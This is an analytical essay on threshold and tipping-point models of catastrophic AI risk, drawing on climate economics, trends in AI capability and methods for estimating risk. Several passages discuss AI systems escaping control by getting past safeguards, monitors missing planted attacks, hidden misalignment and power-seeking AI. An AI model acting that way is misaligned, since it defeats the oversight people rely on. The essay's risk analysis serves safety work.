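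Mathematicians picture an abrupt change using a ball resting in a dip. As some pressure increases, the dip becomes shallower but the ball hardly moves, until the dip vanishes and the ball rolls a long way to another one. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies this picture to AI. The ball's position, x, might be how far a system's behaviour has departed from what people intended. The pressure, α, might be the computing power used in training or the strength of attacks on the system. The ball has a safe resting place near x = 0 until α passes a critical value, when that dip vanishes and x jumps to a large value.

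Perrier's illustrative formula has the sign of α reversed, so that the dip disappears as the pressure falls. A standard equation in Fang, Wang and colleagues' *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (2026) shows the intended behaviour:

dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ

Let φ be the pressure, and let low values of x be safe. When φ is 0, the system can rest at x = −1. Raising φ to 0.3 moves this resting point only to −0.79. At a φ of about 0.385, the safe resting point disappears and x climbs to 1.15. Lowering φ back to 0.3 doesn't undo the change, because the dangerous state is also stable at that pressure. φ would have to fall below −0.385 before x returned to the safe range. A policy that would have prevented the change may therefore be far too weak to reverse it.

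There may be some warning before an abrupt change, because a system recovers from small disturbances more slowly as its safe state weakens. In this equation the rate of recovery falls from 2 when φ is 0 to about 0.9 when φ is 0.3, and to zero at the critical value. Researchers look for this slowing in ecosystems and ocean currents.

But Fang and colleagues describe two other ways a system can leave its safe state, even if that state still exists. A random shock can push it out, or the pressure can change too quickly for the system to adjust. In their simple climate model, the parameters move between the same two sets of values at different speeds. The system stays in its safe state at a speed of 0.16 but tips at 0.18. If AI risk works like this, slower development could prevent a catastrophe even if AI eventually reaches the same capability. An estimate based only on the final level of capability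 would leave out this benefit.

Perrier also argues that if α varies randomly, with no loss below the threshold and a large loss above it, the chance of an extreme loss is roughly the chance that α crosses the threshold. This holds if the loss is largest right at the crossing, as the theorem assumes. But in part of the derivation the loss grows as α moves further past the threshold, which makes extreme losses rarer than crossings. In that case, a government that failed to prevent the crossing could still reduce the harm by limiting how far α rose.

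These are toy models, and Perrier leaves open what α would measure in practice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses a more specific parameter, machine capacity. In one version of the model, AI reduces how much people's reasoning contributes to their knowledge. The stable level of human knowledge declines as machine capacity grows, then disappears when capacity reaches 11.98 in the model's units. That number depends on an assumed strength for AI's effect, so it isn't a forecast, but the model shows how a steady increase in one variable could produce a sudden loss in another.

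### Why uncertainty makes expected risk smooth

Nobody knows where a dangerous threshold for AI might be, and this changes the estimate. Suppose a danger index measures how capable and poorly controlled AI is, and a catastrophe happens if the index ever exceeds some threshold. An analyst's best guess for the threshold is 100, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10. The risk from letting the index rise to x is then

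risk = Φ((x − 100) / 10)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The world still has a cliff in it, but the estimated risk is a smooth S-shaped curve, because the analyst averages over all the places where the cliff might be.

The table shows the effect of a policy that lowers the planned peak of the index by 5. The last column assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 340 million people in the United States, as in the invented example.

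| Planned peak | Risk without the policy | Risk with it | Fall in percentage points | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.62% | 0.13% | 0.5 | 1.7 million |
| 110 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15 | 51 million |
| 140 | 99.997% | 99.977% | 0.02 | 68,000 |

The policy has the same effect on the index in every row. Its benefit is about 30 times as large at 110 as at 75, because at 110 there is a good chance that the threshold lies between the index's values with and without the policy. At 140, the index would still be far past almost any plausible threshold even with the policy.

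Better knowledge of the tipping point's position makes the curve steeper. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 10, lowering the peak from 102.5 to 97.5 would cut the risk by 79 points, but lowering it from 110 to 105 would cut the risk by only 0.6 points. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* explains that estimates of a tipping point's position and certainty determine how the probability of tipping rises with human activity.

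Research can't always narrow the range, though. Kopp and colleagues point out that in some climate models, the Atlantic Ocean's circulation collapses in some runs but not in others with identical greenhouse gas emissions. In those models, no single level of emissions separates safety from collapse. The same could be true of AI if the outcome depended on which group obtained a model first. The risk curve would still be smooth, but some of the smoothness would come from chance, which further research could not remove.

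The curve also changes as the index rises without a catastrophe. Suppose the index has already reached 90 safely, so the threshold must be above 90. The risk from going on to 110 falls slightly, from 84% to 81%. But stopping at 105 prevents 17.8 percentage points of risk instead of 15, because the analyst has ruled out the low thresholds that would have made the policy futile. If the index had already reached 110 safely, returning to 105 would achieve nothing, unless the harm arrives after a delay.

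### When policies are worth more together

Suppose the planned peak is 130. A policy that lowers the peak by 5 reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, from 99.9% to 99.4%. A second policy that lowers it by another 5 reduces the risk by a further 1.7 points. The policies are complements, so each is worth more when the other is in place, but under Martin and Pindyck's hurdle rule, adopting one policy makes the others harder to justify.

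Estimating the effect of each policy separately can therefore lead to rejecting two policies that are worth adopting together. Suppose each policy costs as much as society would pay to lower the risk by one point. Either policy alone lowers the risk by only half a point, so it isn't worth its cost. Together they lower it by 2.1 points, which is worth slightly more than their combined cost. Further cuts are even more worthwhile, and six of them would halve the risk.

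This argument is easy to abuse, because a supporter of a policy that has achieved nothing can always say that the benefits will come with the next one. It also matters mainly to people who think catastrophe is likely. With a normal distribution, a second cut of 5 reduces the risk more than the first only if the planned peak is above 105, which corresponds to a risk above 69%. For someone who thinks the risk is 10%, the planned peak is at an index of about 87, where each policy reduces the value of the next.

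An exception arises when opinion about the threshold is divided. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the threshold is close to 80 and a 90% chance that it is close to 120, with a standard deviation of 3 in each case. At a planned peak of 100, the risk is 10%. Lowering the peak to 90 barely reduces the risk, because the index would still be well past the lower threshold. Lowering it to 80 removes half the risk, and lowering it to 75 removes nearly all of it. In this case, even an optimist should prefer either a strong policy or no policy to a moderate one.

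Extrapolating from the effects of past policies can produce estimates that are too low or too high. An analyst who learned that a cut of 5 lowers risk by half a point at an index of 75 would underestimate the effect of the same cut at 110 by a factor of 30. The opposite error can occur after lowering the peak from 100 to 95, which removes 19 points of risk and leaves 31. Three more such cuts would remove about 29 points, but an analyst extrapolating from the first cut would expect them to remove 57.

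In practice, analysts can't observe a half-point change in the risk of a catastrophe. They would have to extrapolate from something like the number of minor accidents, which might not have the same threshold.

### Climate models with several thresholds

Climate economists have the best-developed models of thresholds that affect one another. These economists ask how much a government should charge for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, given the damage that tonne causes. Two groups added tipping points to DICE, a widely used model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against future warming.

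Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, a draft of work they later published, included three tipping points. The first raises the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 3°C to 5°C. The second halves the rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere, and the third makes damage grow with the cube of temperature instead of the square. Each has an unknown threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between the present temperature and 7.8°C of warming. If warming rises from T to T′, the chance of crossing a particular threshold is

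(T′ − T) / (7.8 − T)

In the model, warming from 1°C to 1.5°C carries a 7% chance of crossing a tipping point. The government knows that it will learn from each increase that doesn't cross one, and that it can change policy if one does.

The tipping points raise the best carbon tax in 2015 from $5.70 to about $11. Separately they would add $2.40, $1.50 and $1.10, so the joint effect is only about 5% larger than the sum in 2015, though it is 30% larger by 2050. Lemoine and Traeger conclude that interactions are not crucial for policy, but the joint effect is close to the sum partly by coincidence. Crossing one threshold makes the others more likely or more harmful, which should raise the tax. But cutting emissions to avoid one threshold also helps to avoid the others, so the tax does not need to rise as much.

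Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016), modelled five specific events: collapse of the Atlantic circulation, loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a more persistent El Niño. They don't give any of these a fixed threshold. Each has no chance of happening until warming reaches 1°C, and its chance in any year after that is

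1 − exp(−b × (1 + F) × (T − 1))

Here b is the event's basic hazard and F is the sum of the effects of any other events that have already happened. Cai and colleagues took both from a survey of climate scientists. At 2°C of warming, the Greenland ice sheet has about a 0.19% chance of tipping each year and the Atlantic circulation has about a 0.06% chance. An event's damage builds up over 50 to 1,500 years, with Greenland taking the longest, until it permanently removes 5% to 15% of world GDP.

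Cai and colleagues report that the best carbon price rises nearly eightfold, from $15 to $116, but interactions between tipping points account for only $7 of the increase. Changing the model's assumptions about how people value risk and the future raises the price from $15 to $36 before any tipping point is included. Adding five tipping points that don't affect one another raises it to $109, and letting them interact raises it to $116.

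Some futures have large effects that don't show up in that average. In one simulated future, Greenland tips first and the carbon price jumps, because meltwater makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, the most damaging of the five events, more likely. When the circulation then collapses, the price drops sharply because nobody can prevent it any longer. The order also matters, because Greenland becomes less likely to tip if the circulation collapses first.

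A third study, *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021), combined published models of eight tipping points. The table compares the three studies. For Cai and colleagues, it starts from the $36 price to exclude the effect of the change in preferences.

| Study | Tipping points | Price without them | Price if they don't interact | Price if they do |
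|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger | 3 | $5.70 | $10.70 | $11 |
| Cai and colleagues | 5 | $36 | $109 | $116 |
| Dietz and colleagues | 8 | $52 | $65 | $65 |

In the first and last rows, the price without interaction is the sum of the separate effects. Dietz and colleagues found no overall difference between the prices with and without interaction because positive and negative interactions cancelled out. For instance, a slower Atlantic circulation cools some countries that would otherwise suffer from the heat. When they left out the two tipping points that reduce the cost of emissions, the other six raised the price by 28.9% when modelled together and by 27.6% when their separate effects were added.

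### Criticisms of the climate models

The studies differ much more on the size of the tipping points' effect than on the size of the interactions. Cai and colleagues object that Lemoine and Traeger specified the likelihood of tipping arbitrarily, and that the climate in their model changes instantly, while real ice sheets and oceans would take decades or centuries. But Cai and colleagues describe their own damage figures as the most debatable part of their model. Varying the damages and the speed of the transitions gives carbon prices from $50 to $166, a range much wider than the $7 from interaction.

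Dietz and colleagues found 52 studies of the economics of tipping points, but only 21 represented the underlying physical process even in simplified form. Their own model leaves out some tipping points and 12 of the 56 possible links between those it includes. Critics led by Steve Keen argued that its results made no sense. In *Reply to Keen et al.* (2022), Dietz and colleagues agreed that the figures were probably too low but defended the model as a foundation for better ones. If warming permanently slows economic growth instead of lowering output in each year, tipping points raise the carbon price in the model by 87% instead of 24.5%, though Dietz and colleagues say the latest evidence doesn't support that extreme case.

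A deeper problem is that such models disagree about whether risk continues after warming stops. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, danger comes only from new warming, so a world that stopped warming at 2°C would be safe from any threshold it had not yet crossed. In Cai and colleagues' model, each year at 2°C brings another chance of tipping. Greenland's ice sheet would have about a 17% chance of tipping within a century at that temperature, and would almost certainly tip eventually.

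Crépin and Nævdal (2020) criticise both approaches in *Inertia Risk*. They propose a model in which the hazard responds to physical changes after a delay, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens can be anything between zero and one. In their climate example, warming causes stress to build up, which can trigger a catastrophe even after the temperature has stopped rising (Stockholm Resilience Centre, *Adding realism to risks*, 2019).

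### Which features apply to AI

A common cause that pushes the world towards several thresholds at once is the feature that carries over most easily. In the invented example, suppose loss of control (A) and an AI-assisted pandemic (B) each have their own threshold on the danger index, drawn independently from the normal distribution above. A planned peak of 87.2 gives each risk its 10% probability. Lowering the peak to 82.2 cuts each probability to 3.7%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 19% to 7.3%. This prevents about 40 million expected deaths, but an estimate for A alone would count only 21 million.

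The weak interactions in climate models are a poorer guide to AI risk. Cai and colleagues chose cautious values for the links between tipping points, and the expected damage from tipping in their main scenario is only about 0.5% of GDP in 2100. Much of the damage from Greenland's melting ice sheet comes so late that it has almost no present value after discounting. AI-related crises might follow one another within months and kill far more people. There is no expert survey, let alone a physical theory, from which to estimate the equivalent of F for AI.

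AI also has no equivalent of global temperature. Computing power is measurable, but better algorithms change how much capability a given amount produces, and two equally capable systems may differ greatly in how safe they are. More capable AI might also help defenders, so risk needn't rise steadily with capability. Policy can also move the threshold. In the example with a normally distributed threshold, defences that raise the average from 100 to 105 reduce risk by exactly as much as a policy that lowers the index by 5. But unlike ice sheets, AI developers and attackers can respond to a policy, and some may work to undo it.

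The disagreement about risk over time matters a great deal for proposals to pause AI development. If catastrophe happens only when capability crosses a new threshold, freezing capability at a level that has so far proved safe removes the danger for as long as the freeze lasts. If existing systems carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, a perfectly enforced twenty-year freeze still leaves a risk of almost 10%. A delayed hazard would fall between these cases. For example, the danger could keep growing for years after AI systems stopped improving if companies went on handing work to them.

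## Whether AI capability and AI risk have been changing abruptly

By late 2026, AI capability was growing very fast, and on several measures the growth had sped up. There is much less evidence of jumps in capability. Risk is harder to track, and it can jump even when capability doesn't.

### Jumps in past technologies

Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts used historical data on 37 trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives, to see how often technologies jump. For each new record, the group extended the earlier trend and counted how many years of progress at the old rate had arrived at once. Ten events were clear jumps of more than a century of progress, and another 53 were smaller or less certain. The first nuclear weapons were among the ten, with thousands of years' worth of progress in explosive energy per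 kilogram.

Large jumps therefore do happen, but we can't use the count to estimate how often to expect one, because the group chose some trends where people had already suggested a jump. Whether a technology brought a jump also depends on the measure. For example, nuclear weapons don't seem to have brought a clear jump in explosive energy per dollar.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A similar problem arose with AI. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose sharply once the model had 13 billion parameters.

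Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these jumps came mostly from researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the same models improved smoothly when given partial credit, and they also produced apparent jumps in image models by scoring them more harshly.

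Later work found that the choice of metric doesn't explain every abrupt change. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when performance was measured with smoother metrics. But such changes may be partly predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. This let them predict, in some cases, whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

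A metric that gives no partial credit may be the right one for estimating risk, because a novice who correctly completes nine of the ten steps in making a pathogen may still have nothing dangerous.

### Task horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

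The doubling time has been getting shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave the earlier figures in this table:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, November 2026 | about 110 days | 10 times |

The last row uses a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, the pattern is accelerating growth. Greenblatt had thought much larger training runs might produce a leap in 2025, but saw no very large jumps.

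A moderate jump would be hard to detect in these data. In early 2026, the longest measured horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) soon judged an earlier forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year much too low. But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which easily includes the roughly 8 hours that steady doubling every 3.6 months would have predicted.

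The long tasks are the weakest part of the data. In its January update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon.

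The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes much more improvement. An analyst who saw only the first increase might mistake it for a jump in capability.

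Progress is also less clear on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful. But the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

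The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This was five points above the previous record and also above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point jump equals about four months of progress at that rate. This is tiny by AI Impacts' method, since a 100-year jump would be 1,400 points. Policy needs a much shorter standard than a century, because even a few months can matter. If a government needs two years to write a rule, a model that arrives four months early shortens that time by a sixth, and several such jumps in a row would take away most of it.

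Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up and found acceleration on three of four metrics. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so companies can train models intensively. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests models without external tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering), so it could easily have missed a change.

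### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI capability could grow much faster if AI does more of the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of this so far. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

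METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks independently. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

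The same data could contain a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a single step up when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, with the same rate of progress before and after. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a step at Mythos also fits well if progress then continued at 1.63 times the earlier rate. With so few models, it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from a jump and how much from faster growth.

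Google DeepMind gave a different account in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, however, The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

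These statements may not conflict. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help may be keeping progress steady. A straight line on a capability chart therefore doesn't show that AI contributes little.

Faster progress also need not keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks whether better AI would add enough research to keep progress accelerating, even with a fixed amount of computing power. The doubling at Anthropic is evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments would not rule out a large speed-up. But that shortage could still limit progress later, and Davidson considers runaway acceleration far from inevitable.

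### Safety that depends on weak models

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or be dangerously misaligned, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if they were. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

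In October, METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

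A safety case of this kind can lapse quickly even if capability grows smoothly. In the invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system tries to escape control, and that the safeguards fail to stop a capable attempt half the time. Escaping takes ten steps, and the system has to succeed at all of them. The risk of losing control (A) is then

20% × (success per step)¹⁰ × 50%

| Success per step | Chance of completing all ten | Risk of A | Expected deaths prevented by halving safeguard failures |
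|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1% | 0.1% | 170,000 |
| 80% | 11% | 1.1% | 1.8 million |
| 90% | 35% | 3.5% | 5.9 million |
| 95% | 60% | 6.0% | 10 million |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 17 million |

When the system succeeds at 63% of steps, its own failures prevent nearly all the harm, so better safeguards look almost worthless. If its success rate rises to 90%, the same safeguards become 35 times as valuable. The table may also understate the change, because a more capable system would probably be better at getting past the safeguards. An analyst who valued a monitoring rule by its effect on today's models would measure it when it matters least, and a company that waited for the risk to become visible might not have time to build the safeguards.

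Reviews also take time. The models in Anthropic's report dated from 15 July, and METR published a further review on 5 November. By then, the trend in task horizons implied roughly another doubling. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

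Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR, read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In a securities filing earlier that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. This judgement was about research speed, not catastrophic risk, but it shows how quickly an assessment can become outdated.

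Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A sudden change would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic above holds without one.

### Why harm might stay gradual

Many researchers expect harm to grow slowly even if capability doesn't. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects of AI depend on how fast people and institutions adopt it, and that adoption could take decades. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. Hospitals and banks have rules that slow the use of unreliable systems, and new drugs or weapons still require physical experiments. Defenders can use the extra time to prepare.

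Some evidence for this now comes from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their employees' real work. For September 2026, the benchmarks implied that the best models could complete tasks of about 27 hours with 80% success. The companies' figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of this gap arises because the forecast used the best available model, but for the same models, the benchmark estimates were still 33 and 41 times too long.

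A constant gap would only delay the effects. If horizons on real work were always a thirty-third of those on benchmarks, they would double just as often and lag by about 18 months. More importantly, Naam claims the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. The data cover only a few months at one company, but if the pattern lasted, it would be strong evidence for gradual change.

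The argument from slow adoption works best for harms that require widespread use, such as mass unemployment or a gradual transfer of decisions to AI. It is weaker for an AI-assisted pandemic, because one group with a laboratory might be enough to cause one, although the physical work in the laboratory would still limit that group. It is weakest for a loss of control inside an AI company, which can use a new model widely before anyone outside has access to it.

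### Data that would tell the views apart

The next few models will help to show whether Mythos was a single step. In dprkay's account of METR's chart, Anthropic's scores were rising by about 29 points a year after the acceleration, which implies about 15 a year before it. If there was only a step, the rate should fall back towards 15. A rate that stays near 29 would suggest a lasting but limited speed-up, and one that keeps rising without faster growth in computing power would suggest that AI is speeding up its own development. To check this, researchers would need the scores and dates of unreleased models, and would have to state in advance how large a departure counts as a jump.

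To measure AI's contribution directly, a company could randomly assign research projects to use either its newest model or an older one, then compare the results. Several companies could also measure horizons on real work in the same way for a few years. These horizons should keep falling further behind benchmarks if the gradual view is right, and start to catch up if the opposing view is right.

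To measure risk, which none of this would do, evaluators could test each new model on harmless tasks that have as many steps as dangerous ones, and publish its success rates per step and for the whole task. If the per-step rate rose steadily while the whole-task rate jumped, that would be a warning that danger is growing faster than skill. Companies could also report what share of deliberately planted attacks their monitors miss with each new model. If that share rose as models got better at completing the multi-step tasks, safeguards would be weakening at the same time as they became necessary.

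## Estimating linked risks when the probabilities are poorly known

Analysts have several methods for estimating AI risks from people's judgements about steps, pathways and policies. Each method has to account for dependence somewhere, and a common mistake is to multiply probabilities that people estimated for each step in isolation.

### Chains of conditional probabilities

Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* splits one catastrophe into six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

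| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

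The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps is correct when each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it can go wrong when people give the overall probability of each step instead. Suppose four steps each have a 50% probability overall, but all depend on whether AI systems are hard to control. If they are, each step independently has an 80% chance, and if they aren't, each has a 20% chance. With even odds between the two, all four steps happen about 20.6% of the time. Multiplying the four overall probabilities gives 6.25%, less than a third of the right answer.

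An analyst can start with the correct probability for every step in a chain and still misjudge a policy's effect. Suppose the AI systems are clumsy in half of the futures that reach Carlsmith's fourth step, and have a 10% chance of taking the fifth, disempowering humanity. In the other half they are skilled and have a 70% chance, so the average is 40%. A monitoring rule that stopped all the clumsy systems would halve the probability of the fourth step. An analyst who left the fifth at 40% would report that the total probability had halved, from 5.1% to 2.6%. But only skilled systems would get past the rule, so the fifth probability would rise to 70% and the total would fall only to 4.5%.

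### Causal pathway models

A causal pathway model is a diagram of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, and it can show where several catastrophes share a step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does this for six risks. For biological weapons, the pathway runs from a hazard (an AI model that can help to make them) through an event (someone releases a pathogen) to mass deaths. The paper attaches no probabilities because its purpose is to find places to intervene. In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Herrington describes a tree of AI threats where users enter their own probability for each pathway and can test how much their conclusions depend on it.

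A step shared by several risks is awkward to show in a tree because it has to appear on several branches. In the invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that thieves steal a powerful model. After a theft, loss of control (A) and a pandemic (B) each have a 50% chance, independently, and neither happens without a theft. Each risk is then 10%, and the chance of at least one is 15%. Security that halved the chance of theft would lower this to 7.5%. Now suppose an analyst treats the two branches as independent and halves the chance of theft only on A's branch. The total appears to fall from 19% to 14.5%, a drop of 4.5 percentage points instead of 7.5, so the analyst misses two-fifths of the benefit.

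### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can also estimate how likely an outcome is if a policy passes. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders were also in place.

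Asking about both measures together was wise. Suppose the experts had considered them separately and thought that each would halve the 1.5% risk. Multiplying the two effects would leave a risk of 0.375%. But the remaining risk would be 0.75% if both measures stop the same attackers, and zero if they stop entirely different attackers.

A conditional forecast can be accurate and still give the wrong idea of what a policy does. Suppose half of all futures contain alarming AI incidents. Without a new law, the chance of catastrophe is 20% in those futures and 5% in the rest, and the law would cut both figures by a quarter. Legislators pass it in 80% of the alarming futures and 20% of the others. An accurate forecaster would put the chance of catastrophe at 12.75% if the law passes and 8% if it doesn't. The law looks harmful because legislators tend to pass it when the danger is already high. Forecasters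 can correct for this by making separate forecasts for alarming and calm futures, or by imagining a vote so close that chance decided it.

### Panels of experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others think. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 AI experts. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

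The separate ratings don't determine the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each of the 18 risks had a probability of exactly 10%, that chance would be 85% with independent risks and 10% with risks that always happened together. A panel could ask directly how likely it is that none of the 18 happens.

Averaging experts' estimates can introduce the same error. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 90% chance and another gives each a 10% chance, assuming any earlier step has happened. Averaging the estimates for each step and then multiplying the averages gives 25%. Multiplying each expert's estimates first, then averaging the results, gives 41%. The second figure is higher because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next.

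*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study comparing 11 categories of legal and policy measures. In January and February 2025, the researchers, from the US research organisation RAND, asked 24 US experts over three rounds whether each category was desirable and feasible as a way to make AI developers reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

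The experts were not very hopeful. They were unsure about most categories, and their doubts about feasibility grew over the three rounds. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising.

This ranking doesn't show which measures would reduce risk most. A mandatory standard might rank low because Congress is unlikely to pass it, and the experts did consider comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. A policy estimate needs separate figures for the chance of adoption and the effect after adoption.

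RAND's summary doesn't include the spread of opinion or any ratings for combinations of measures. Combinations could matter a good deal. For example, Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from being sued for testing AI systems. These would probably be more useful alongside a programme that rewards researchers for disclosing what they find.

### Writing scenarios and pricing them

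A panel can only rate the dangers that someone has thought to ask about. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify more of them. An agency writes a detailed story about a catastrophe that has never happened, and underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate its likelihood and cost. The agency adds the result to its estimate of total risk, publishes it and writes another story. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, which then carry 5,000 people.

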